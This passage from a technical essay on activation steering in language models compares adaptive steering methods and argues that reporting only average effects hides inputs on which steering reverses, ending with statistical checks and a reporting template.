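where λ is the overall strength and p(h) is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the text is of the undesired kind. The classifier learns from 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. The method can also scale interventions other than an added vector.

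Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered three models away from toxic text, adding the vector to the attention outputs that feed the residual stream. For each method they chose the setting with the lowest toxicity among those that kept two measures of general ability close to normal. The toxicity scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | No steering | Difference of means | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
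| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

Scaling also gave lower toxicity than three earlier conditional methods under the same limits. CAST turns steering on or off according to the input, MERA sets the steering strength by the distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation that leaves harmless inputs mostly unchanged.

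Hsu and colleagues tested dynamic scaling on their own 11 tasks and found it about as accurate as a fixed strength, or worse. They attribute this partly to the classifier, which learns when to steer but not how strongly. The two studies also measured different things. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues gave a method credit for leaving neutral text unchanged, whereas nearly all of Hsu and colleagues' test prompts were ones it was meant to steer, so deciding when to steer could help little.

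The toxicity results are also averages, and this method is less able to correct reversals. Since p(h) is never negative, it can shrink the reversed effect of a small push but can't change its sign. The classifier also doesn't identify which inputs reverse. If steering makes the answer to a toxic prompt worse, the gate will probably still open because it responds to toxicity.

### Changing the direction for each input

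If gᵢ · v is negative, the experimenter can also change v. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, train a small neural network f that scores how strongly an activation shows a behaviour. They then steer in the direction that raises the score fastest:

h′ = h + α∇f(h)

Here ∇f(h) is the gradient of the score at the current activation. Because f is nonlinear, its gradient points in different directions for different inputs. The full method steers several layers at once and trains one scoring network for all of them, so that the changes across layers are coordinated.

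Li and colleagues report the share of inputs on which the logit difference moved the intended way, which few papers on adaptive steering do. They tested seven behaviours from the multiple-choice questions that Tan and Braun had also used. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a fixed difference-of-means vector at one layer moved the logit difference the intended way on 53.5% of inputs, while Steering Vector Fields did so on 82.2%. In Qwen3-14B, the figures were 50.7% and 80.1%. Li and colleagues also plotted the slope of each question's logit difference over a range of steering strengths. With the fixed vector, the slopes often clustered on both sides of zero, while with Steering Vector Fields they mostly formed one cluster above zero.

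This is direct evidence of fewer reversals, but varying the direction accounts for only part of it. For four of the behaviours in Llama, Li and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the method. Averaging their results gives:

| Method | Inputs moved as intended |
|---|---|
| Fixed direction, one layer | 57% |
| Fixed directions, several layers | 57% |
| Varying direction, one layer | 62% |
| Varying directions, several layers, trained separately | 63% |
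| Varying directions, several layers, trained together | 83% |

Varying the direction at a single layer raised the share by only about five percentage points and made no difference on questions about narcissism. Most of the gain appeared only when Li and colleagues also coordinated the layers.

Answer letters may also explain part of the improvement. On the narcissism questions, five other methods moved either 49.8% or 50.2% of inputs the intended way. These two numbers add up to 100%, which suggests that each method pushed the model towards the same letter on every question and succeeded when that letter marked the narcissistic answer. A direction that varies by input can do better by pushing towards A on some questions and B on others. This would reduce reversals even if the method had only learned to find the right letter, without making the model more narcissistic.

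The free-text results are some evidence against such a narrow explanation, since those prompts had no answer letters. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 4, and Llama's overall score was 2.20 without steering, 2.23 with a fixed vector at one layer and 2.86 with Steering Vector Fields. But these are averages, so the evidence for fewer reversals comes only from the multiple-choice results.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, choose from a small set of directions instead of computing a new one for each input. For each attention head they use, they sort the activations with the behaviour into two to six clusters, and those without it into the same number. They pair the clusters so that the directions from one side to the other are as similar as possible. When a new input arrives, the update is

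a′ = a + ασv*(a)

where a is the head's output, σ is a measure of how much that head's outputs vary, and v*(a) is the chosen direction. One version picks the direction that lines up best with the current activation, and another picks the one belonging to the nearest cluster.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Wang and colleagues multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can be truthful by declining to answer. Across six models, the version that picks the best-aligned direction improved this score by an average of 34% over no steering, compared with 16% for a fixed direction at the heads. About half of the 34% came from Gemma-2-2B, whose score roughly doubled, from 0.28 to 0.57. The other five models improved by about 20% on average.

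Wang and colleagues also measured how often Llama-2-7B gave uninformative answers. The rate was 37% without steering, 45% with a fixed direction and 15% with the best-aligned direction. They suggest that truthful activations form several clusters, one of them for refusals, and that a fixed direction tends to push inputs towards refusal. This is useful evidence about one way that steering fails, but it compares overall rates, so it doesn't show how many individual answers got worse.

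Other methods learn the adjustment from more examples. *Learning to Steer* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, builds a separate steering vector for each training input by contrasting two prompts designed for that input. A small network then learns to predict the vector from the input's activation. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues suspect that steering often works less well than prompting because most methods make the same fixed change to the activations at every token position. They propose a more flexible transformation.

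*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) goes further by adding small trained corrections to the attention weights, so that the change in activation depends on the context. It beat prompting on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards concepts, in all six models tested. Because it alters the weights, it is closer to fine-tuning than to steering as usually defined. The paper reports benchmark averages, so it is unclear whether fewer inputs responded in the opposite direction to the one intended.

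### One direction for all inputs or one for each

For small pushes, the claim that a direction controls a behaviour requires one v for which gᵢ · v is positive on every input the claim covers. When the direction can change, each input needs only some vector that works for it, which is a much weaker condition. Setting v equal to gᵢ gives

Δᵢ ≈ α|gᵢ|²

which is positive whenever the gradient isn't zero. The same trick would work for an arbitrary behaviour, such as preferring whichever answer contains more vowels. Success on every input would then show only that the output depends on the activation, which is true of any layer the output is computed from.

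Learned methods have a harder task because they must choose a direction for new inputs without access to the right answer. If they succeed, a useful direction must be predictable from the activation. The earlier failures were then at least partly due to the fixed vector, since the same inputs respond to a different direction. But the success depends on both the model and the added function. A flexible function could identify which answer shows the behaviour and steer the model towards it, even if the model had no general direction for that behaviour.

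Changing only the strength keeps the direction fixed, but it can still weaken the claim if the strength can be negative. A small push along a random direction has the opposite of the intended effect on roughly half of the inputs, so an experimenter who could choose the sign for each input would get the intended effect on nearly all of them, even if the direction had nothing to do with the behaviour. The push might have to be large, though.

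Hsu and colleagues found that random directions do become much more effective when the strength is learned. The table gives average accuracy over the 11 tasks, using directions extracted with their preferred method:

| Direction | Strength | Qwen-7B | Llama-70B | Llama-8B | Llama-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted | Fixed | 65.1% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 51.3% |
| Random | Fixed | 32.0% | 35.6% | 24.7% | 22.9% |
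| Extracted | Learned | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 58.9% |
| Random | Learned | 72.4% | 65.6% | 63.1% | 46.5% |

In Qwen, a random direction with learned strengths did better than the extracted direction with a fixed strength. Even changing a single entry of the activation at each layer reached 64% to 67% in the three larger models. So the 86.5% in Qwen is poor evidence about the extracted direction by itself. The extracted direction's lead of 12 to 22 percentage points over random directions with strengths learned in the same way is better evidence.

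The extracted directions also detected the concepts more accurately than random ones, averaging 93% to 97% across layers and tasks, compared with 66% to 68%. This supports Hsu and colleagues' argument that their method keeps a meaningful direction, although a direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily control it.

Dynamic scaling weakens the claim less because its strength is never negative. If it worked on every input where the gate opened, it would support a claim about one direction for that kind of input. The experimenter would still need to specify those inputs and count the reversals among them.

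To check whether the direction needed to vary, the experimenter can average the vectors that the method chose on the training inputs, add that average as a fixed vector on new inputs, and count the reversals again. If reversals remain rare, the claim about one direction still stands, with a better vector than the difference of means. If they become common again, the variation was necessary. Jafari and colleagues make a related comparison, measuring the cosine similarity between MetaSteer's average shift for each concept and the difference of means. They point out that a low similarity is evidence only against the difference of means, since another fixed direction might still work.

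## Reporting an effect so that its variation can be seen

Running a model on the same inputs with and without an intervention gives an effect for each input. Reporting more than the average of these effects usually takes a few extra lines in a table and no further computation. Even so, several common practices hide how the effect varies across inputs.

### Five practices that hide variation

The simplest way to report an effect is to give only its average. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) gives both an average and its breakdown, so we can see what the average alone would have hidden. The study steered a model on questions about social groups. Half of the questions were ambiguous, so the right answer was "unknown", and the other half contained enough information to answer. Steering changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 346 of the 1,500 ambiguous questions (23.1%). From that average alone,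 a reader could conclude that steering made the model somewhat more cautious about every group.

| Category | Ambiguous questions moved to "unknown", out of 250 | Answerable questions moved to "unknown", out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 199 | 208 |
| Gender identity | 69 | 82 |
| Physical appearance | 34 | 11 |
| Disability | 25 | 3 |
| Age | 11 | 1 |
| Nationality | 8 | 7 |

Religion accounts for 58% of the moves on ambiguous questions. Steering also moved the model to "unknown" on most of the religion questions that it could have answered, and it got only 8.4% of them right.

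Readers can also mistake the standard error shown by error bars for the spread of the effects. Suppose one direction has an average effect of 1.0 and another 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 2.4 over 1,000 prompts. The standard errors are below 0.08, so the error bars are far apart, and the second direction may seem to have the larger effect on almost every prompt. If the effects are normally distributed and independent, it has the larger effect on only 56% of prompts. P-values can be misread in the same way. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses paired t-tests, corrected for multiple tests, to check whether steering lowers a model's scores on average. This is a sound test of the mean, but a small p-value would not show that most of the scores fell.

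A curve averaged over prompts can hide the prompts on which steering has the opposite effect. If each unit of strength adds 1 logit on 80 prompts and subtracts 1 on the other 20, the average effect rises from 0.6 at strength 1 to 1.8 at strength 3, where its 95% confidence band runs from about 1.3 to 2.3. A reader could conclude that stronger steering works better on every prompt, although the effect on those 20 prompts falls from −1 to −3. Drawing a faint line for each prompt, or bands that contain the middle 50% and 90% of prompts, would show the opposite effects.

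Researchers can also exaggerate an effect by choosing the strength or layer that works best on the test prompts. If ten strengths all had no effect and their errors were independent, at least one would appear significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. Neighbouring strengths usually share much of their error, which lowers this figure, but the chosen strength still tends to look better than it is. It may have worked best partly because its effect happened to reverse on few of the test prompts, so a reader would expect too few reversals on new prompts.

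The last practice is dropping prompts before averaging. Leaving out prompts that the unsteered model gets wrong is fairly harmless, as long as the paper says so, because that rule doesn't depend on the intervention. Dropping prompts because of the steered output is much riskier. Suppose steering improves 40 of 100 answers, turns 20 into gibberish and leaves 40 unchanged. If the experimenter discards the gibberish as invalid, steering appears to improve half the answers and harm none.

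### What recent papers report

Four more papers from 2026 show how much this varies. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) removed a direction for capitulation, in which a model gives up a right answer because the user objects. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) removed directions for demographic cues, such as slang, that change which films a model recommends. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited activations on reworded multiple-choice questions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's earlier answer influences its next one.

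| Subject | Summary of the effect | Information about single inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Capitulation | Change in rate, with a 95% interval | Paired counts, for comparing kinds of objection |
| Demographic cues | Mean change, effect size and a curve over strengths | A plot with one dot per sample, for how two cues combine |
| Reworded questions | Signed mean and mean absolute size, with intervals | Counts of repaired answers and of inputs that beat the control |
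| Earlier answers | One slope fitted across pairs of conversations | Combined in the slope |

In Qwen2.5-7B, Aamir and Bin Adil found that removing the direction lowered the rate of capitulation from 17.8% to 13.0%. The change of −4.8 percentage points has a 95% interval from −8.3 to −1.2, calculated by resampling whole questions. The rates correspond to 107 and 78 capitulations in 600 exchanges, so removal could have prevented 29 capitulations and caused none, or prevented all 107 and caused 78 others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average change was +1.4 points, with an interval that included zero. Removal may have had no effect there, as the paper concludes, or it may have prevented some capitulations and caused about as many others.

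Removing the direction also affected the model's first answers, so the comparison keeps only questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the removal. This makes sense for studying capitulation, since the model must first give a right answer before it can abandon one. But if the removal made some first answers wrong, the −4.8 points don't include that harm. The number of questions excluded for this reason should appear next to the result.

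Aamir and Bin Adil use paired counts to compare kinds of objection. Of 339 questions put to Qwen2.5-14B, 33 led to capitulation only after a plain objection and 10 only after an emotional one. The two overall rates, 19.5% and 18.8%, are much closer, and they conclude that the aggregate is misleading. However, the difference between two rates for the same outcome on the same questions must equal the difference between the paired counts divided by the number of questions, here (33 − 10) / 339, or 6.8 percentage points. The overall rates must therefore measure something else, probably by including cases where the model withdrew its answer without giving another. Printing the counts beside the rates makes this kind of mismatch easy to catch.

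Yan and colleagues report Cohen's d, which divides a mean by a standard deviation. It shows variation better than a p-value does because it doesn't grow with the sample size. For Qwen3-8B, d ranges from 0.24 to 1.04 over six targets, and all six changes are statistically significant. If each d uses the standard deviation of the paired changes, and these changes follow a bell curve, about 15% of samples moved the wrong way at d = 1.04 and about 40% at d = 0.24. The real changes may not follow a bell curve, so a count of the samples that moved the wrong way would be better.

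They also plot how the share of race-related films falls as the strength of removal increases. At strength 5, the share fell by 0.128 in one setting, or about 0.6 films in a list of five. That average could come from most lists losing one such film or from a few lists losing all of them. Strength 1 deletes the activation's component along the direction, while strength 5 replaces it with −4 times its original value, so the result at strength 5 doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the direction.

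Yan and colleagues check whether removing one cue leaves another intact, and give results at the strength that reduced the target most. They disclose this choice and provide the full grid of strengths, so readers can see how much it matters. Seven of 18 settings showed a significant reduction, but some of those reductions may be smaller on new conversations.

*Written Once, Read Differently* expresses each causal effect as a share of the influence it is meant to explain. If κᵢ is the influence of the earlier answer in pair i and eᵢ is the edited effect, the slope through the origin is

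share = (sum of κᵢeᵢ) / (sum of κᵢ²)

Pairs with a large κ dominate the share, which is meant to equal 1 when the edit reproduces the whole influence. Suppose one pair has κ = 10 and the edit reproduces it fully, while nine pairs have κ = 1 and the edit has an effect of −1 on each. The share is 91 / 109, or 0.83, although the effect has the wrong sign in nine of the ten pairs. A scatter plot of eᵢ against κᵢ would show the wrong signs.

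In one test on Qwen3-32B, Hu and colleagues changed a question's context and an internal activation, separately and together, and measured how far the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate ones. Over 601 pairs of questions, this difference averaged 0.02 logits, with an interval that included zero, but its average absolute size was 0.20 logits. So the two changes interacted, in opposite directions on different inputs. The average absolute size needs a baseline, because it would be positive even if the differences came only from rounding error.

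Their search for a useful edit also shows how an average over all inputs can miss an effect on a few. The edit reversed the change that a rewording caused in one component's output. In a first test over all eligible rewordings, its average benefit was indistinguishable from zero for each of three kinds of rewording. In other data, an attention component in a late layer scored 0.05 over 357 rewordings but 1.18 on the 11 that had made the model fail. That pattern could have been an artifact of the search, so they fixed a new rule before testing it on 250 new questions. The edit repaired 13 of 27 failures, while random directions repaired none in 108 attempts. The paper includes the first, negative result and labels which analyses came before and after looking at the data.

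### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Some researchers check their results as they arrive and stop when the average looks convincing. An ordinary 95% interval is then no longer valid, because it assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Each check gives the interval another opportunity to exclude zero by chance.

In the method from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), the researcher first declares the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The method then estimates the mean score over those distributions and gives an interval for it at each sample size. The probability that at least one of these intervals misses the true mean is at most δ, usually 5%, so the researcher can check the results at any time and stop sampling for any reason.

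The simplest version shares out the permitted error over all possible looks. After n inputs, the interval extends on either side of the observed mean by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The values of δₙ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to exactly δ, so the total risk stays below 5% however often the researcher looks. The resulting interval is wider. At 2,000 inputs it extends 0.070 on either side, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of interval with a fixed sample size.

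A second version is much narrower when the scores vary little. For every candidate value m of the mean, a hypothetical gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against m. Each new score Y multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(Y − m), where the bet λ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval consists of every m for which the capital has not yet reached 20.

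Asiaee tested both versions on circuits in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a set of components that researchers think produces a behaviour. The score was the share of the normal logit difference restored by copying the circuit's normal activations into a run on a corrupted prompt. Average scores ranged from 0.959 to 0.972 for circuits of different sizes. With 2,000 inputs, the betting interval extended only about 0.005 on either side of the average. For the largest circuit, 357 inputs were enough to certify an average of at least 0.95.

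The guarantee applies only to the declared mix of interventions. In a small image classifier, Asiaee compared the full network with a pruned version while swapping internal values between images. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Similarly, in a steering experiment, an interval for strength 1 gives no guarantee for strength 2.

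It also gives little information about reversed inputs, because the recovery score is clipped. A result below 0 counts as 0, the same as no effect. Suppose copying the activations restores the whole logit difference on 97% of inputs, and on the other 3% moves it in the wrong direction by three times the gap it was meant to close. The clipped average is 0.97, while the unclipped one is 0.88. Clipping does keep a few extreme values from dominating the average, and Asiaee argues that such values often come from unnatural interventions.

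An average close to 1 limits how common reversals can be. Each reversed input scores 0, so if the average is 0.97, at most 3% of inputs can be reversed. If the average is 0.50, the limit is about half of all inputs, and collecting more data narrows the interval without lowering that limit. An interval of 0.50 ± 0.005 is consistent with both a set in which every input scores 0.5 and a set in which half score 1 and half reverse. An average of unclipped logit effects doesn't limit how common reversals can be.

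The method can still certify the share of reversed inputs if the researcher scores each reversed input 1 and every other input 0. For a fixed sample size, the general formula requires 738 inputs to estimate this share to within five percentage points. An exact binomial calculation, which Asiaee also recommends for yes-or-no scores, needs fewer inputs when reversals are rare. For example, if none of 59 randomly chosen inputs reverses, the true share is below 5% with 95% confidence.

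### Other samples and other models

An interval accounts for the sampling of inputs, but a paper's main result is often a selection based on the averages, such as a layer or a set of components. Small errors in the averages can change the selection a lot. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this for circuits by resampling each dataset 100 times and repeating the whole search. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, and found an average of 0.56 across their models and tasks. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

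Changing the method sometimes mattered even more. On one task in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, estimating and combining the scores differently gave a circuit that had an overlap of only 0.09 with the typical one. The circuits for that task had 10 to 33 connections, so a few borderline choices could account for much of the difference. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. They also recommend disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

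Directions should also be checked for how much they vary with the data used to compute them. Jalal-Kamali compared the difference of means with a direction from a regularised classifier. The two directions separated test requests about equally well, but the classifier's directions from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the difference of means. Reporting the classifier's direction from one half alone would not have shown this variation.

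Resampling prompts can't show whether a finding holds in another model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what justifies extending a finding from one instance to others. Researchers rarely say which population of models they want their findings to cover, and the available models are not a random sample of any population. Trott notes that the definition could also include prompts, which would make the right population even harder to identify.

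A finding can also generalise in some respects and not others. Trott proposes five respects: what a component does, when it develops in training, where it sits, how it interacts with other components, and where it lies in the space of weights or activations. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after about 2 billion training tokens, but in different layers. For steering, a claim that "the direction works at layer 13" might therefore not hold in another model, even if some direction at another layer has the same effect. The pattern of reversals would need a separate test in each model.

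### When an average is the right summary

The average is the best summary for some questions, such as which of two directions works better overall. The researcher can apply both to the same prompts and average the differences, which often vary much less than the effects themselves. Asiaee used this approach to compare two ways of pruning a network. The error rates of the two methods differed by 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of 1.6 points under the betting method, so the comparison was conclusive.

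Averages are also useful for screening. Someone with 1,000 candidate directions can't examine every effect of each one, but can discard those with poor averages early. With the simple fixed-sample interval and a permitted error probability of δ/1,000 for each candidate, the same precision takes only about 2.9 times as many prompts per candidate as testing a single direction. Screening on the average alone can discard a direction whose strong effects have opposite signs and cancel out. Recording the mean absolute effect as well would catch it. The surviving directions then need to be tested on new prompts, because the best of 1,000 averages is probably higher than that direction's true average effect.

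The average effect, multiplied by the number of requests, also gives the total impact. If steering lowers the rate of harmful answers by 2 percentage points, a service with a million similar requests should expect about 20,000 fewer harmful answers, however the effects vary between requests. But this calculation lets each harmful answer that steering causes cancel one that it prevents, and it works only when the effect is measured on outcomes rather than logits.

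### A reporting template

The template below is short enough for most papers. It uses the effects from the earlier 100-prompt example (+8 on 10 prompts, +0.5 on 60 and −0.4 on 30). The set-up and control are invented.

| Item | 100-prompt example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 prompts drawn at random from 2,000 |
| Intervention | Difference of means added at the last token, layer 15, strength 1 |
| How the settings were chosen | On 50 other prompts |
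| Prompts dropped | None |
| Output measure and noise | Logit difference; no change when repeated at strength 0 |
| Average effect (95% interval) | 0.98 (0.51 to 1.45) |
| Standard deviation | 2.39 |
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | −0.4, 0.5, 8 |
| Moved as intended, unchanged, reversed | 70, 0, 30 |
| Average size of reversals | −0.4 |
| Top tenth's share; average without it | 82%; 0.20 |
| 20 random directions of the same length | Typical size on one prompt 0.3 |

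A plot or file of all 100 effects should accompany the table, so that readers can calculate anything it leaves out.

The line on noise should also state the numerical precision. Aamir and Bin Adil found that running the same model at either of two lower precisions changed roughly one label in ten. If the steered and unsteered runs used different precisions, the difference alone could produce apparent gains and reversals.

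The control line is important because it helps show whether an effect is specific to the chosen direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares each candidate with 100 random directions of matched length and 10 directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) has no such control for its removal experiment on 48 prompts, and labels the result preliminary for that reason. In the example, the reversals of −0.4 are only slightly larger than a random direction's typical effect. The vector does lower the score on those 30 prompts, but any vector of that length might do the same.

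For yes-or-no outcomes, the numbers of inputs that gained and lost the behaviour replace the percentiles. Harms that the score can't register, like the three Minerva answers that got worse while remaining wrong, need a separate count. An audit of video question-answering, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), adds the smallest net change that the experiment would detect 80% of the time. At the 5% significance level this is about

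2.8 × √(share of inputs that changed / n)

If 10 of 100 inputs gained the behaviour and 4 lost it, the smallest net change the experiment could reliably detect is about 10 percentage points. The observed net gain of 6 points would not be statistically significant, but an experiment this small would often miss a real gain of that size.

The completed template can then be compared with whichever of the three claims the paper makes.

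| Claim | Evidence it needs | 100-prompt example |
|---|---|---|
| The direction matters somewhere | An effect on one input far outside what random directions do to it, or an average that clearly beats the control | Supported by the ten prompts at +8 |
| It matters for most inputs | A share moved by at least a stated amount, with an interval entirely above 50% | Supported for any positive shift (70%, interval 61% to 79%) but not for shifts of 1 logit or more (10%) |
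| It acts the same way on each input | Almost no reversals in a large sample and, on the stricter reading, a small standard deviation | Refuted by 30 reversals |

The second claim depends on the smallest shift that matters, so the researcher should choose that amount before seeing the effects. One clear reversal in a sample refutes the third claim, but no sample can fully prove it for inputs outside the sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs reverse, the researcher needs 299 randomly chosen inputs with no reversals.
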